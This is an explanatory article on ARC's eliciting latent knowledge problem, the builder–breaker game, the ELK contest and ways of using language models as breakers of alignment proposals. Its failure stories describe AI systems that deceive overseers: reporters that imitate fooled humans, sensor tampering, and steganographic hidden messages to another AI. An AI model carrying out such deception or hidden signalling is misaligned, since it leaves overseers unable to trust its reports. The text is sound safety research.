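# Language models as breakers: using AI to find counterexamples to alignment proposals

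## Eliciting latent knowledge and the builder–breaker game

AI alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Much of the work is experimental, but some is theoretical. A researcher writes an alignment proposal, which describes a training method or a design and argues that it would produce a well-behaved system. Other researchers then look for a counterexample, a concrete, coherent account of how a system could go through that training and still do something clearly bad. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, can write such accounts too. The best-known setting for this kind of criticism is a problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and the two-player research game that developed around it.

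The problem of eliciting latent knowledge and the builder–breaker game both come from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley that Paul Christiano founded in 2021. A visitor's account, *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), mentions ARC's reputation for unusually theoretical and abstract work. Christiano, Cotra and Xu presented the problem and the game together in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), and played several rounds to show why the problem is hard.

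### The diamond in the vault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the running example of the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. An AI operates the actuators because the useful combinations are too complicated for the owner to work out. The AI is built around a learned model, the predictor, which takes in the camera feed so far and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. People rate the forecast videos, another model learns to predict the ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions whose forecast has the highest predicted rating.

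The weakness is that people rate only the video. Some plans keep the diamond safe, but others produce a video of a safe diamond when the diamond is gone, and a search for good-looking forecasts has no reason to avoid them. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives a simple example in which a thief tapes a photo of the diamond to the camera lens. The AI was trained to get good ratings and the photo earns one, so the thief has not outwitted it.

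More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and his co-authors did not want to rely on them, partly because sufficiently sophisticated plans might defeat any set of sensors, and partly because the owner would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself. They preferred to ask the AI. If the predictor correctly forecasts what a doctored camera will show, something in its computation must reflect the doctoring. Information that the model uses internally but does not show in its output is called latent knowledge. To get at it, the designers attach a second component, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

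The owner would not need to understand how the theft worked. In the comments under *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the work, Ajeya Cotra wrote that a robber may use technology beyond human comprehension, as long as people can still understand the outcome, that the diamond is gone.

An appendix states the problem more exactly. It starts from an "unaligned benchmark", a model whose parameters θ an optimiser has chosen to minimise some loss (a number measuring how badly the model does its task). A solution to ELK must supply a changed architecture and a changed training procedure that uses a similar amount of computation. The new model must run about as fast as the benchmark and do about as well on the original task. When asked a question, it must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than some other answer. The limits on computation and speed matter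 because people would have a strong incentive to build the untruthful system if a truthful one were much slower or needed much more computation. Christiano and colleagues did not formally define "knows". They thought they could manage without a formal definition as long as the failures under discussion were flagrant.

### Two reporters with the same training score

The obvious way to train the reporter is on questions that people can already answer. A weak AI runs the vault, so human labellers can follow everything it does and any tampering it attempts is crude. The labellers answer questions about what happened, and researchers train the reporter to match those answers, hoping it will keep giving true answers when a stronger AI runs the vault and people can no longer follow what it does.

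To see how this might fail, ARC used a simple model in which the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The reasoner uses the net to calculate how probable each value of a variable is, given what it has observed. The two nets can have different variables. The human's might have one for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's might have a separate variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

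ARC wants the reporter to be a direct translator, which computes the human's variables from the predictor's. It finds the points that contain the diamond, checks which of the human's options they fall under, and answers accordingly. ARC fears that the reporter will instead be a human simulator, which uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person watching that video would conclude, and gives that conclusion as its answer.

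| What happens | What the camera shows | What a viewer concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trap stops the robber | Diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| The robber takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| The robber takes the diamond behind a flawless fake image | Diamond | Safe | **Gone** | **Safe** |

Training can include cases like the first two rows, but the reporters give identical answers there, so they have identical loss and the data does not favour either one. They differ in the third row, which cannot go into the training set with a correct label because the image fools the person who would label it.

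Labelling errors favour the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose labellers get one training case in a thousand wrong. The human simulator reproduces their errors and keeps a perfect score, while the direct translator gives the true answers and is marked wrong on those cases. ARC mostly assumed clean labels, since the problem remains even without errors. Its researchers said only that it was not obvious which reporter training would produce, and that this was enough to make them look for something better.

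### How the game goes

That argument is one round of the game. The builder proposed training on questions people can answer confidently. The breaker replied with a test case, a hypothetical world with only the relevant details, in which the predictor and the human reason with different Bayes nets. The builder then said which reporter training should produce in that world (the direct translator), and the breaker described a bad reporter it might produce instead (the human simulator). The test case and the bad reporter together make up a failure story.

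The builder can then ask for more detail and look for an inconsistency, or argue that training would arrive at the good reporter. If the objection holds, the breaker needs a new story. Otherwise, the builder must offer a repair or a different proposal, although in practice ARC often let the builder first revise the description of the reporter they hoped to get. In later rounds, the builder tried richer training data and then penalties on features such as the reporter's complexity or computing time. The breaker had a reply each time, though some replies were weaker than others.

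ARC would count it as a success to find either a method that appears to work on paper and is ready for testing, or a test case that defeats every method anyone can think of and undermines the feeling that ELK ought to be possible.

A builder usually starts with a rough idea that could become many different training methods, and the breaker tries to defeat them all at once, because ruling them out one at a time would be far too slow. The builder adds details only when that proves difficult, which gives the breaker more specifics to attack. The human simulator is a failure story that applies to many proposals. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski (2022) restated it without the vault, as the point that feedback that fits the behaviour we want to teach will also fit a system that has learned to model the feedback process itself. Anyone who proposes to teach by feedback therefore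 has to explain why the method would not produce such a system.

Demski also thought it was a mistake to see the game as a contest, because among safety researchers both players want a plan that works. The breaker mainly guards against accepting a bad proposal, and the builder against rejecting a good one. On this view, an objection to a technical detail is a fairly good sign for the builder, because a breaker who thought the whole plan was doomed should have objected to its basic idea instead.

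### Why ARC works in the worst case

ARC plays the game under a worst-case standard: a proposal fails if any plausible case breaks it, however unlikely. Real neural networks surely do not reason with one tidy Bayes net, but ARC argued that this assumption about the predictor is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible, and that a sound training method should not fail if it holds.

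Part of the motive is the fear that a method that depends on people outsmarting the AI may work well up to roughly human level and then fail soon afterwards, with few warnings and little time to find a replacement. Experiments may not reveal this in advance if current models are too weak to show the problem.

Christiano and colleagues also thought this approach would be faster, because they could test many training strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement and test one. A strict standard shrinks the space they have to search and lets them work with toy cases simple enough to reason about. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges on its website that the approach may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. Alignment researchers disagree about whether this drawback outweighs the benefits.

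### What ARC works on now

In December 2021, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* expressed hope for significant progress within a year. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. No one has announced a solution that ARC accepts, and researchers are still working on how to state the problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl et al., June 2026) formalizes the problem using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how an agent's decisions, its goals and the variables around it affect one another.

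The Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved from proposing ways to train reporters to looking for explanations of what networks do. Its 2022 *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* laid out a plan for ELK with three hard steps: define what counts as an explanation, find explanations for important behaviours, and check whether the explanation found accounts for a particular instance of a behaviour. In the vault example, the forecast usually shows a diamond because there is a diamond. If a forecast showed one for some other reason, the third step should detect it.

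In 2025 the aim narrowed to beating random sampling at understanding a network's outputs, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*. Sampling here means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. This method can miss catastrophic behaviours, which may be too rare to appear in a sample.

Michael Winer gave the fullest recent account of the Alignment Research Center's work in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), which presents his own views and not the organisation's. The central conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, is that for any architecture and any degree of precision, there is a "mechanistic" estimator that does at least as well as sampling, on average over random instances of that architecture. "Mechanistic" has no settled definition, but the rule of thumb is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles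 observed behaviour.

Winer gives an example from number theory. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ is scored +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. A sampler adds up the scores of *m* numbers and divides by *m*, which assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. The mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that the scores average zero and are uncorrelated, so each checked number carries information only about itself. It therefore divides the same total by 2³⁰. The presumption could be wrong, but ARC is betting that whenever it is, there is some structural reason that one could find and feed into the estimator.

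The Alignment Research Center (ARC) already has an estimator that beats sampling for randomly chosen multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network, and has opened a public contest to improve on its algorithms. In the longer term, ARC plans to watch a model during training, pick up structure as it forms, use that structure to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. This plan is quite different from the diamond example, but the old worry still applies, because sampling would pass a reporter that answers every easy question correctly. The part of the plan closest to ELK is a tool for detecting outputs that look good for the wrong reasons. Winer lists it as optional, says it is mostly set aside for now, and admits to having no idea how it would work. Christiano is again head of ARC, as Patel (2026) noted in *Paul Christiano*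 when introducing an interview with him in November.

### Why give the breaker's part to a language model

Few people can play the breaker well. When the ELK report came out, ARC consisted of Christiano and Xu, and the report ended its argument by asking many more researchers to take up the game. A language model can make many attempts. On a related task, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had one copy of a model attack the definition of a concept and another copy repair it, and ran thousands of these cycles across 20 concepts.

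The worst-case standard suits a breaker of this kind. One good failure story is enough to defeat a proposal, so a model that is wrong nine times out of ten could still be useful if someone can identify the correct story with reasonable effort. That may be difficult. Running a program can often confirm whether a bug reported by a model is real, but a failure story about a superhuman vault guard can't be tested this way because no such guard exists. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful about automating the alignment research that experiments and formal methods can check than about the rest, which he calls conceptual. Most failure stories about ELK proposals are conceptual in this sense.

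## What a failure story must show to count as a counterexample

Many claims have the form "whenever conditions H hold, result P holds". A counterexample is a case where H is true and P is false, and one is enough to refute the claim. For example, the number 2 refutes the claim that every prime number is odd, because it is prime and even. The number 4 is also even, but it doesn't refute the claim because it isn't prime. A counterexample to the claim that a computer program is correct is a permitted input that produces an incorrect output, and *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) tests whether language models can construct such inputs for faulty programs.

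An alignment proposal makes a claim of the same form, although its author may never write it out. P is the behaviour the proposal is supposed to guarantee. H contains the proposal's own assumptions, such as those about training data and computing budget, plus whatever is plausible about how training goes and what sort of model it produces. A failure story therefore has to describe a plausible training run that follows the proposal and ends with the system violating P. Keeping the story within H is harder than inventing a bad ending, mostly because nobody has said exactly what H is.

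### What counts as a bad answer

ELK defines P fairly precisely, as the requirement that the reporter not give a bad answer when it knows better. Christiano and colleagues ask the breaker to show that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. Suppose the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond because the plan is to swap the real one for a convincing fake. It can also predict how people use words like "diamond" and "still in the room". If the reporter then answers that the diamond is still in the room, it is hard to dispute that all three conditions are met.

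They also give a longer checklist for disputed cases. The question should concern some real thing, Z, with effects that people roughly understand. A model should do better at the task by taking Z into account. Some feature of the model's computation should track Z, and the model's good performance should depend on that tracking, both in general and on the input in question. This last condition guards against crediting a model with knowledge because some number inside it happens to correlate with the truth. Even if a story meets every condition, the builder may still argue that the model didn't really know, and people have to judge that argument.

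Borderline cases don't count as counterexamples. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake has clearly stolen it, but it is less clear whether someone who replaces its carbon atoms one by one over many years has. Similarly, if people believe that miasma causes flu and an AI knows about viruses, nothing the AI answers about miasma gives the breaker a counterexample, because the human concept is too crude for the question to have a definite answer. In the comments under *ARC's first technical report*, one of ARC's researchers admitted to having no precise definition of "no ambiguity", and was more comfortable using the group's definitions to settle a particular counterexample than offering them as formal ones.

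### Why H is the hard part

Unlike a theorem, which comes with its hypotheses, a training proposal usually describes the data and the loss but leaves out what networks of the relevant size can learn, which of the many models that fit the data would result from training, and what the people checking the answers could notice. The breaker has to supply these assumptions, and can easily assume too much.

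Christiano and colleagues would not accept a story in which a reporter answers every question correctly unless the year is 2022, when it outputs "banana". If the training data contain nothing from 2022, this reporter fits them perfectly and then fails. But realistic regularisation, meaning the pressures in training that favour some models over others that fit equally well, should rule it out. They do accept the human simulator as a counterexample, although it also fits the data and then fails. Accepting one and not the other requires a judgement about which models training might plausibly produce.

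The closest ARC has come to writing H down is in the rules of a contest it ran in early 2022. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists features of a hypothetical world, and an entry had to work in a world with all of them at once or argue that some were impossible or inconsistent with each other. In brief:

- Translating the predictor's variables into human concepts can be arbitrarily complex and take arbitrarily much computation.
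- The predictor's model is far larger than the human one, but a short description can generate it, as a few physical laws can generate an enormous simulation.
- A human simulator can cheaply do all the inference it needs to match the direct translator on any question a person thinks of asking.
- A model can sometimes work out what people will believe before it works out what is true.
- Some tampering looks innocent, leaves nothing that later investigation could reveal, and has no similarity that people could recognise to the tampering they can detect.

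Most of these features look arbitrary unless they are read as a record of earlier rounds, in which a breaker added a feature of the world to defeat one proposal and every later proposal then had to handle it. The Alignment Research Center's prizes rewarded proposals that forced a breaker to add something new to the test case. The center offered $5,000 for any proposal that the existing list couldn't defeat, and up to $50,000 for one that was especially promising or took a new idea to break.

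The rules also give the breaker a general method, which is to assume that you "get what you train for". If the builder trains a model on some loss, the breaker looks for a model that chooses its outputs purely to minimise that loss, and asks whether it behaves well. Most of the counterexamples that follow come from this method.

### Better labels, with help from AI

The human simulator gets a perfect score because the labels come from people watching the video, so the builder could try getting labels from someone who knows more. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the result. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator considers numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer checks for numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes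 that nothing happened. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the wrong answer in training, while the direct translator gets the right one.

The breaker replies with a better simulator, one that reasons with human concepts as thoroughly as it can. This simulator checks all hundred vulnerabilities and finds number 9. It is wrong only when the predictor has missed the trick, and then the direct translator is wrong too, so training no longer favours the truthful reporter. The simulator will still miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

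The next repair is to improve human understanding. AI assistants run experiments, develop hypotheses and explain what they find, and the operator uses their work to stage tampering that an unaided person could not devise or follow. Training now rewards agreement with the best-informed people the project can produce. The breaker grants, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest and competent.

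The objection is that the assistants may need more computation than the predictor's training did to acquire the same knowledge. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its loss, produced the predictor, whereas the assistants extend human knowledge by a process more like ordinary science. Christiano and his co-authors compare the computation needed to train a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, with the computation needed to train a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second could easily be much greater. A solution to ELK may use only a little more computation than the untruthful system, so the assistants may reach that limit before people have caught up with the predictor. The bad reporter then simulates the best-informed people possible within the limit, so it agrees with every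 label but misses whatever those people would miss.

A builder could still win this round by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, using similar resources. Christiano and colleagues say this would be a fair response, but they don't see how to make the argument.

### Penalising complexity

If the labels can't separate the two reporters, perhaps a penalty can. Training would then minimise

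total loss = answer loss + λ × penalty,

where λ is a positive number that sets how much the penalty matters. When both reporters answer every training question correctly, their answer losses are equal and the one with the smaller penalty wins, whatever the value of λ.

Penalising complexity is natural because the direct translator sounds simpler than the human simulator. The simulator has to contain a model of how people think the world works and a procedure for reasoning with it, while the translator only has to map each human concept to the predictor's variables.

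Christiano and colleagues test this idea on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change according to three simple rules. Their predictor tracks individual cells, but the people in this world see only the number of live cells in each large block and think in terms of objects that sit still, flicker or move. To answer a question about an object, the direct translator has to store the pattern of cells that makes it up, while the human simulator has to store how the objects behave.

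This example uses invented numbers to show how the comparison can depend on the size and number of stored patterns. The human simulator takes 8,000 bits: 6,000 for the behaviour of 20 kinds of object, 1,500 for the reasoning procedure and 500 for reading the video. The direct translator takes 1,000 bits for looking things up, plus one bit for every cell in each pattern it stores. If a pattern has *n* cells, the translator needs 1,000 + 20*n* bits to answer questions about all 20 kinds of object, or 1,000 + *n* for only one.

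| Size of each object | Translator, 20 objects | Translator, one object | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 cells | 3,000 bits | 1,100 bits | 8,000 bits |
| 20 × 20 cells | 9,000 bits | 1,400 bits | 8,000 bits |
| 100 × 100 cells | 201,000 bits | 11,000 bits | 8,000 bits |

With small objects the penalty works as intended. Once a pattern has more than 350 cells, the human simulator is simpler and training picks it. The builder can repair the proposal by training a separate reporter for each kind of question. The human simulator gets no benefit from this, because it needs most of its model to answer even one question well, so the threshold rises to 7,000 cells. But it is still a threshold, and H puts no upper limit on the size of the patterns. (The table keeps the simulator's length fixed. In the original analysis it grows as the objects get larger, but more slowly than the number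 of cells, so the translator still loses in the end.)

Christiano and colleagues concede that this kind of example isn't very realistic and that the physical world is only finitely complex, but they think other mismatches between human and machine concepts could have the same effect.

Another repair penalises reporters that work with many predictors. The direct translator depends on the details of one particular predictor, while the human simulator needs only the actions and the video, so it would work with almost any predictor. The breaker responds with a reporter that stores a description of one predictor and compares it with the predictor it has been given. If they match, it simulates a human, and otherwise it outputs nonsense. This reporter works with exactly one predictor, so it avoids the penalty. Storing the description takes extra bits, but the rules of the Game of Life fit in a few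 lines even when the grid is enormous. If the description took 500 bits, an invented figure, the bad reporter's total would rise to 8,500, still far below 201,000.

The short description in ARC's list comes from this, and it may be the most doubtful item there. A good predictor of the real world also needs information about what the world is like to start with, including a great deal about people, and that takes a long description. Christiano and his co-authors think the proposal fails anyway, though they say the question isn't completely settled.

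### Penalising time and late variables

The builder might penalise the time a reporter takes, because simulating a person's reasoning seems slower than looking up an answer. But looking up an answer can also be slow if the predictor has 10¹³ variables and most questions involve a large share of them.

This isn't enough for a counterexample, because the human simulator's time isn't fixed. It tries its best to work out what the video implies, which could take a very long time if the puzzle is hard. The direct translator may be able to reuse work that the predictor has already done. The breaker must therefore add that no training question requires such hard reasoning from the simulator but not from the translator. Encrypted text is an example of how this could happen. The simulator would take far too long to recover the message, but the predictor can't recover it either, so the direct translator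 has no advantage. Christiano and colleagues say this counterexample leaves much more hope than the earlier ones, because someone might design a set of questions that are hard for the simulator and easy for the translator. The contest rules also left this possibility open.

A related idea is for the builder to penalize reporters based on which of the predictor's variables they read. The predictor computes the predicted video last, but the direct translator can use variables computed earlier, such as the ones that represent the diamond. So the penalty counts all the computation needed to produce the variables a reporter reads, plus the computation the reporter does itself. If the penalty left out the reporter's own computation, a reporter could read only the raw inputs and redo the predictor's work without penalty.

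Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and leaves with the diamond, and the screen later rips. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip, because that determines what a viewer will believe.

The breaker's reporter stops and reports that the diamond is safe as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be there or that people will believe it will. People's beliefs are correct on the training data, so this shortcut never produces a wrong answer there, and training will favour it if it ever saves time. A more careful robber might first tamper with the camera so that nobody could ever notice a theft, then steal the diamond only if the tampering worked. At the moment of tampering, it is already settled that nobody will believe there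 was a theft, although it isn't yet settled whether there will be one. The reporter therefore stops there and reports that the diamond is safe.

### Rewarding usefulness to another AI

The Alignment Research Center's ELK contest received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* announced 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The largest group of winning proposals rewarded the reporter for being useful to a second AI.

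Rewarding answers that vary with the predictor's internal state would not rule out a bad reporter. The idea is to favor the direct translator, since only its answers change when a theft leaves the video unchanged. But a bad reporter can use the internal state as a source of randomness, picking one of the worlds that a person would consider possible given the video and describing it. Its answers would then vary a great deal without revealing anything useful.

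So the builder asks for variation that carries information. In the most common version, the reporter scores better when a second AI can use its answers to guess the predictor's internal activations (the numbers its network has computed) more accurately. The second AI has limited computing power, so it shouldn't be able to decode answers that depend on the activations in a convoluted way. Describing what is really going on looks like an efficient way for the reporter to help it.

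Steganography, hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text, is more efficient. The reporter can word "the diamond is safe" in thousands of ways and use the choice as a code. It can also encode information in arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check. Either way, its output gives the second AI plenty of information about the activations but gives people only what they would have believed anyway.

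Builders responded by restricting the reporter to a few fixed answers and requiring its answers to different questions to be consistent. The breaker then needs facts that these restrictions leave open. What is happening on the dark side of the moon is one, but builders can easily avoid it by asking only relevant questions. Tampering is harder to avoid, because once people consider it possible, the video no longer settles many details of the scene, including whether any tampering occurred. The reporter could choose its answers about all those details to encode its message.

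It isn't obvious that a reporter could do this with a realistic amount of computation. The Alignment Research Center accepted the simple form of steganography as a counterexample because it thought such channels were essentially always available. For the harder form, it had to make what it considered a substantial extra assumption, that efficient encoding was possible in at least some cases. Proposals that the simple form defeated got only an honourable mention, while those that could be defeated only with the extra assumption won prizes.

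### What makes one counterexample better than another

A valid counterexample may still be of little use if the builder can avoid it by changing one line of the proposal. Demski argues in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* that the breaker should target a proposal's central idea and try to rule out as many similar proposals as possible. The Alignment Research Center covered about 90% of the contest entries by grouping them by the counterexamples that defeat them.

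Several entrants hoped to detect the human simulator by the model of human reasoning it must contain. They expected that it would be easy to turn into a program that predicts human behaviour, or that its internal workings would resemble such a program's. The breaker answers all these proposals with one counterexample, an obfuscated human simulator, which gives the same answers as the original but has scrambled internal workings that nobody can easily adapt to another purpose. As long as simulating a human is much simpler than translating, the scrambled simulator can also be simpler than the translator.

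The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* groups some earlier suggestions by what they rely on. Some rely on further sensors or experiments to expose any tampering, and others rely on hidden tampering resembling tampering that people can see. The last item in the list of world features rules out both, so a builder who invents a new kind of sensor will meet the same objection.

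Simple steganography does worse by this measure because, although it defeats a whole family of proposals, a rule about wording repairs most of them. The human simulator survives many more repairs, because the breaker can have it simulate whatever process produces the labels. The breaker can also make a counterexample harder to repair by conceding as much as possible. For example, the breaker granted that the AI assistants were honest, so a better way to keep them honest wouldn't rescue that proposal.

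A general story can be too vague to check. Christiano and colleagues compare an informal counterexample to an informal proof, which mathematicians accept when they believe they could write out the details. If a breaker tries to supply the details and can't, the objection was probably a mistake. The Game of Life example exists partly to avoid this vagueness, and its reporters are written out almost as computer code.

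In an exchange under *ARC's first technical report*, a commenter acting as builder proposed measuring how far each state in the predictor's model is from the nearest state in the human's model. Two states are close if they lead to similar predictions whatever one does next, and a predictor state that is far from every human state is flagged. When the builder pressed for details, the breaker described a state in which the camera and the controls have been connected to a box that simulates the world as people expect it to be. Its predictions all match those of a state in the human's model, so the distance is zero and the state is not flagged.

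The commenter replied that the AI would have no reason to seek this state, since it earns the same rating as an honest one and few courses of action lead to it. The breaker answered that honest success gets harder as people set more ambitious tasks, while building the box stays about equally hard, so at some point the box becomes the easier way to get a good rating. This exchange strengthened the objection by adding a reason for the AI to tamper.

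### Demski's version with probabilities

Demski, who sees the builder and the breaker as partners, thinks the builder should state the assumptions (H) behind a safety argument, make them as few and as plausible as possible, and reason soundly from them to a guarantee worth having.

*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* then gives the breaker two jobs. The first is to look for cases that satisfy the stated assumptions and still end badly, which are counterexamples in the strict sense. The second is to show that an assumption is less plausible than it looks by describing a plausible case in which it is false. Such a case violates H, so it doesn't refute the proposal's claim, but it shows that the claim may not apply to the real world. For a safety plan, that can be just as serious.

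The game doesn't have to use ARC's worst-case standard. If the builder claims only that a plan will probably work, the argument has to include probabilities, and the breaker can attack those. Suppose the argument depends on at least one of several tossed coins landing heads, and the breaker points out that they might all land tails. With ten coins the chance of this is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if the result would be a catastrophe. With a billion coins the chance is small enough to ignore.

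An unlikely failure story can still matter, because it may be one of many. Suppose the builder claims that a plan fails at most 1% of the time. One story with a probability of 0.2% doesn't contradict this claim, but six similar, mutually exclusive stories with that probability do, because their probabilities add up to 1.2%. So Demski wants the players to consider how many similar stories the breaker could easily have told.

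A breaker who describes a system seizing control of the reward signal is pointing out that rewards alone can't rule such a system out. People who read a lot of alignment research may come away thinking that researchers expect any system trained on rewards to do this, but Demski says they are mistaking the breaker's statements for predictions.

### Does the game throw away good ideas?

A user called TurnTrout makes the most detailed objection in the comments under *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. TurnTrout thinks the game leads researchers to accept one speculative danger after another until they have discarded the most promising approaches because of problems that may never occur, and are searching "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space".

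TurnTrout's example is a network that first learns by imitating data and then gets a reward for approaching diamonds. The breaker will say that the network might come to care about the reward process instead of diamonds. TurnTrout conjectures that the network has no detailed model of its own training at the start of the second stage. The first rewards would then strengthen whatever in the network already represents diamonds, and it might never come to care about the reward process. This may be wrong, but researchers could investigate it by finding the concepts the network uses in its decisions and watching how the rewards change them. TurnTrout would rather ask under what conditions the bad outcome happens than rule out the simple method.

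Demski replied that the builder is free to make this argument. The game is a heuristic search in which players look more closely at ideas that seem promising and can return to an abandoned one if the others do badly. A counterexample makes an idea less promising but doesn't rule it out permanently. If the counterexample depends on a testable assumption, the builder's next move is to test it. TurnTrout accepted much of this and said the complaint was about how people had seemed to play the game, not about the ideal version.

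Demski's reply works well for the game with probabilities, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint about ARC's game. Under ARC's worst-case standard, the builder can't dismiss a case as improbable. The builder must show that it is impossible, inconsistent or not something training would produce, and an experiment on today's networks will seldom show that. So someone who thinks the diamond network would probably turn out fine has a good reason to keep working on it, even if ARC has ruled it out.

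The two also disagreed about how much we can learn from experiments. Demski is wary of drawing conclusions about very capable future systems from current ones, and compares it to guessing what lies beyond the next hill by examining the ground on this side. A large enough network might contain, by chance, small parts that already model the training process, and training would then have to select against them. TurnTrout expects that it would, at least early on, because training strengthens simpler features first. Demski answered that a measure of simplicity that reliably excluded models of the training process would mostly solve the problem, but that nobody had found one.

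## How a language model is set to break a proposal

There is no standard procedure for getting a language model to attack an alignment proposal. Researchers have built most of the parts for other tasks, though, and the attack-and-repair cycles that Drucker and Mahowald ran on definitions come close to the whole loop. Each attack and each repair came from a separate model instance (a fresh conversation), and the prompt for an attack asked for a concrete, realistic case that the definition would get wrong. For an alignment proposal, the loop could look like this:

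| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim | The proposal as its author wrote it | The promised behaviour (P) and a list of assumptions (H) |
| Choose the background | Published counterexamples, or nothing | A prompt |
| Sample | The same prompt, many times | Dozens of candidate failure stories |
| Discard | All the candidates | A few distinct stories worth a person's time |
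| Repair | One story and the proposal | A changed proposal, or a reason why the story fails |
| Repeat or stop | The changed proposal | Another round, or a verdict |

### Stating the claim

Someone proposing to penalise complex reporters might write only that the penalty will favour the direct translator. When spelled out, the assumptions in H include correct labels, a training process that finds the reporter with the lowest total loss, and a direct translator that is simpler than the human simulator. ARC uses its Game of Life example to challenge the assumption about simplicity, so a model that lists that assumption has already done much of the breaker's work. If the model leaves it out, or adds something the author never assumed, later rounds will test a different proposal. The author should therefore check the list before anyone starts sampling.

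The breaker can then drop assumptions one at a time and look for a failure. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) made practice problems in mathematics this way in *Learning to Disprove*. For example, dropping "greater than 2" from the theorem "every prime number greater than 2 is odd" leaves a false statement, and the problem is to find the counterexample, 2. Some theorems have more conditions than they need, so dropping one doesn't guarantee that a counterexample exists. Likewise, if a model drops an assumption from an alignment proposal and finds no failure, the assumption may be unnecessary, or the model may have missed a failure.

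A language model asked only for "problems" with a proposal will probably return a list of worries. It is better to ask for a failure story that specifies what the training data contain, what system results from training, why that system scores as well as the intended one, and what it later does that is clearly bad.

Whether to supply known counterexamples depends on the purpose. A team that wants new objections can give the model ARC's list of world features and ask for a counterexample that depends on something not on the list. To test the model, the team has to leave the list out, though the ELK report may still have been in the model's training data. Earlier rounds may be less useful as background than expected. In Drucker and Mahowald's experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, a model judge accepted 35% of the counterexamples from instances given the whole history and 36% from those given only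 the current definition.

### Sampling and discarding

For CriticGPT, OpenAI's bug-finding model, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, searched over 28 samples for each program. They forced the model to pick out passages and comment on them, then chose the critique with the highest value of

predicted human rating + *k* × number of passages criticised.

A larger *k* selects longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more nitpicks and invented bugs. ARC's worst-case standard seems to favour a large *k*, as long as someone has time to check the extra stories.

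Many of the candidates will be the same counterexample with different details. A story about a photo taped to the lens and one about a fake screen in front of the camera both describe the human simulator if the reporter goes wrong for the same reason in each. One workable test is whether the same repair defeats both stories. Matching stories by wording would miss duplicates. It might also merge the simple simulator with the improved one, which checks all hundred of the camera's vulnerabilities and survives a repair that defeats the simple one.

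Weak stories are harder to remove. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes a filter that keeps a critique only if a model that reads it goes on to give a correct answer and the critique itself is relevant and useful. The relevance check is needed because a model may correct its answer for reasons unrelated to a vague critique. Nobody has the correct answer for ELK proposals, so only the relevance check remains, and it needs a judge.

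Unsupported claims slow the judge down. The charity evaluator GiveWell has tried using AI to criticise its own reports, and one reader complained that the output on water turbidity gave no sources. A breaker should at least quote the sentence of the proposal it is attacking, as CriticGPT does with code.

### Repair, and when to stop

The surviving stories go to a builder, which can be a person or another model. Drucker and Mahowald told the model instance repairing a definition not to change the subject, make the definition trivial or just list exceptions, but it often listed exceptions anyway. A builder could patch an ELK proposal the same way, banning each hidden message channel as the breaker finds it without removing the incentive to hide messages.

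A builder can also accept a bad objection. *ReCrit* (2026) trains models to avoid this with a reward based on comparing their answers before and after criticism. The largest reward is for correcting a wrong answer, and the largest penalty is for abandoning a right one. Keeping a right answer gets a small reward, and staying wrong gets a small penalty. In a builder–breaker loop, each bad objection that the builder accepts makes the proposal longer and gives the breaker more to attack.

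Valid counterexamples became scarcer as Drucker and Mahowald's chains went on, so it makes sense to have a person check the results after a few rounds instead of letting the loop run for fifty. A natural rule is to stop when every new story is a duplicate, though this doesn't show that the proposal is sound, because the model may have run out of ideas.

### One model or several

The simplest setup is a single prompt, or a single conversation in which the model proposes something and then attacks it. In self-play, separate instances of one model act as builder and breaker, so the breaker doesn't see the builder's reasoning. But both instances share the same training, so the breaker may miss an assumption that the builder also missed.

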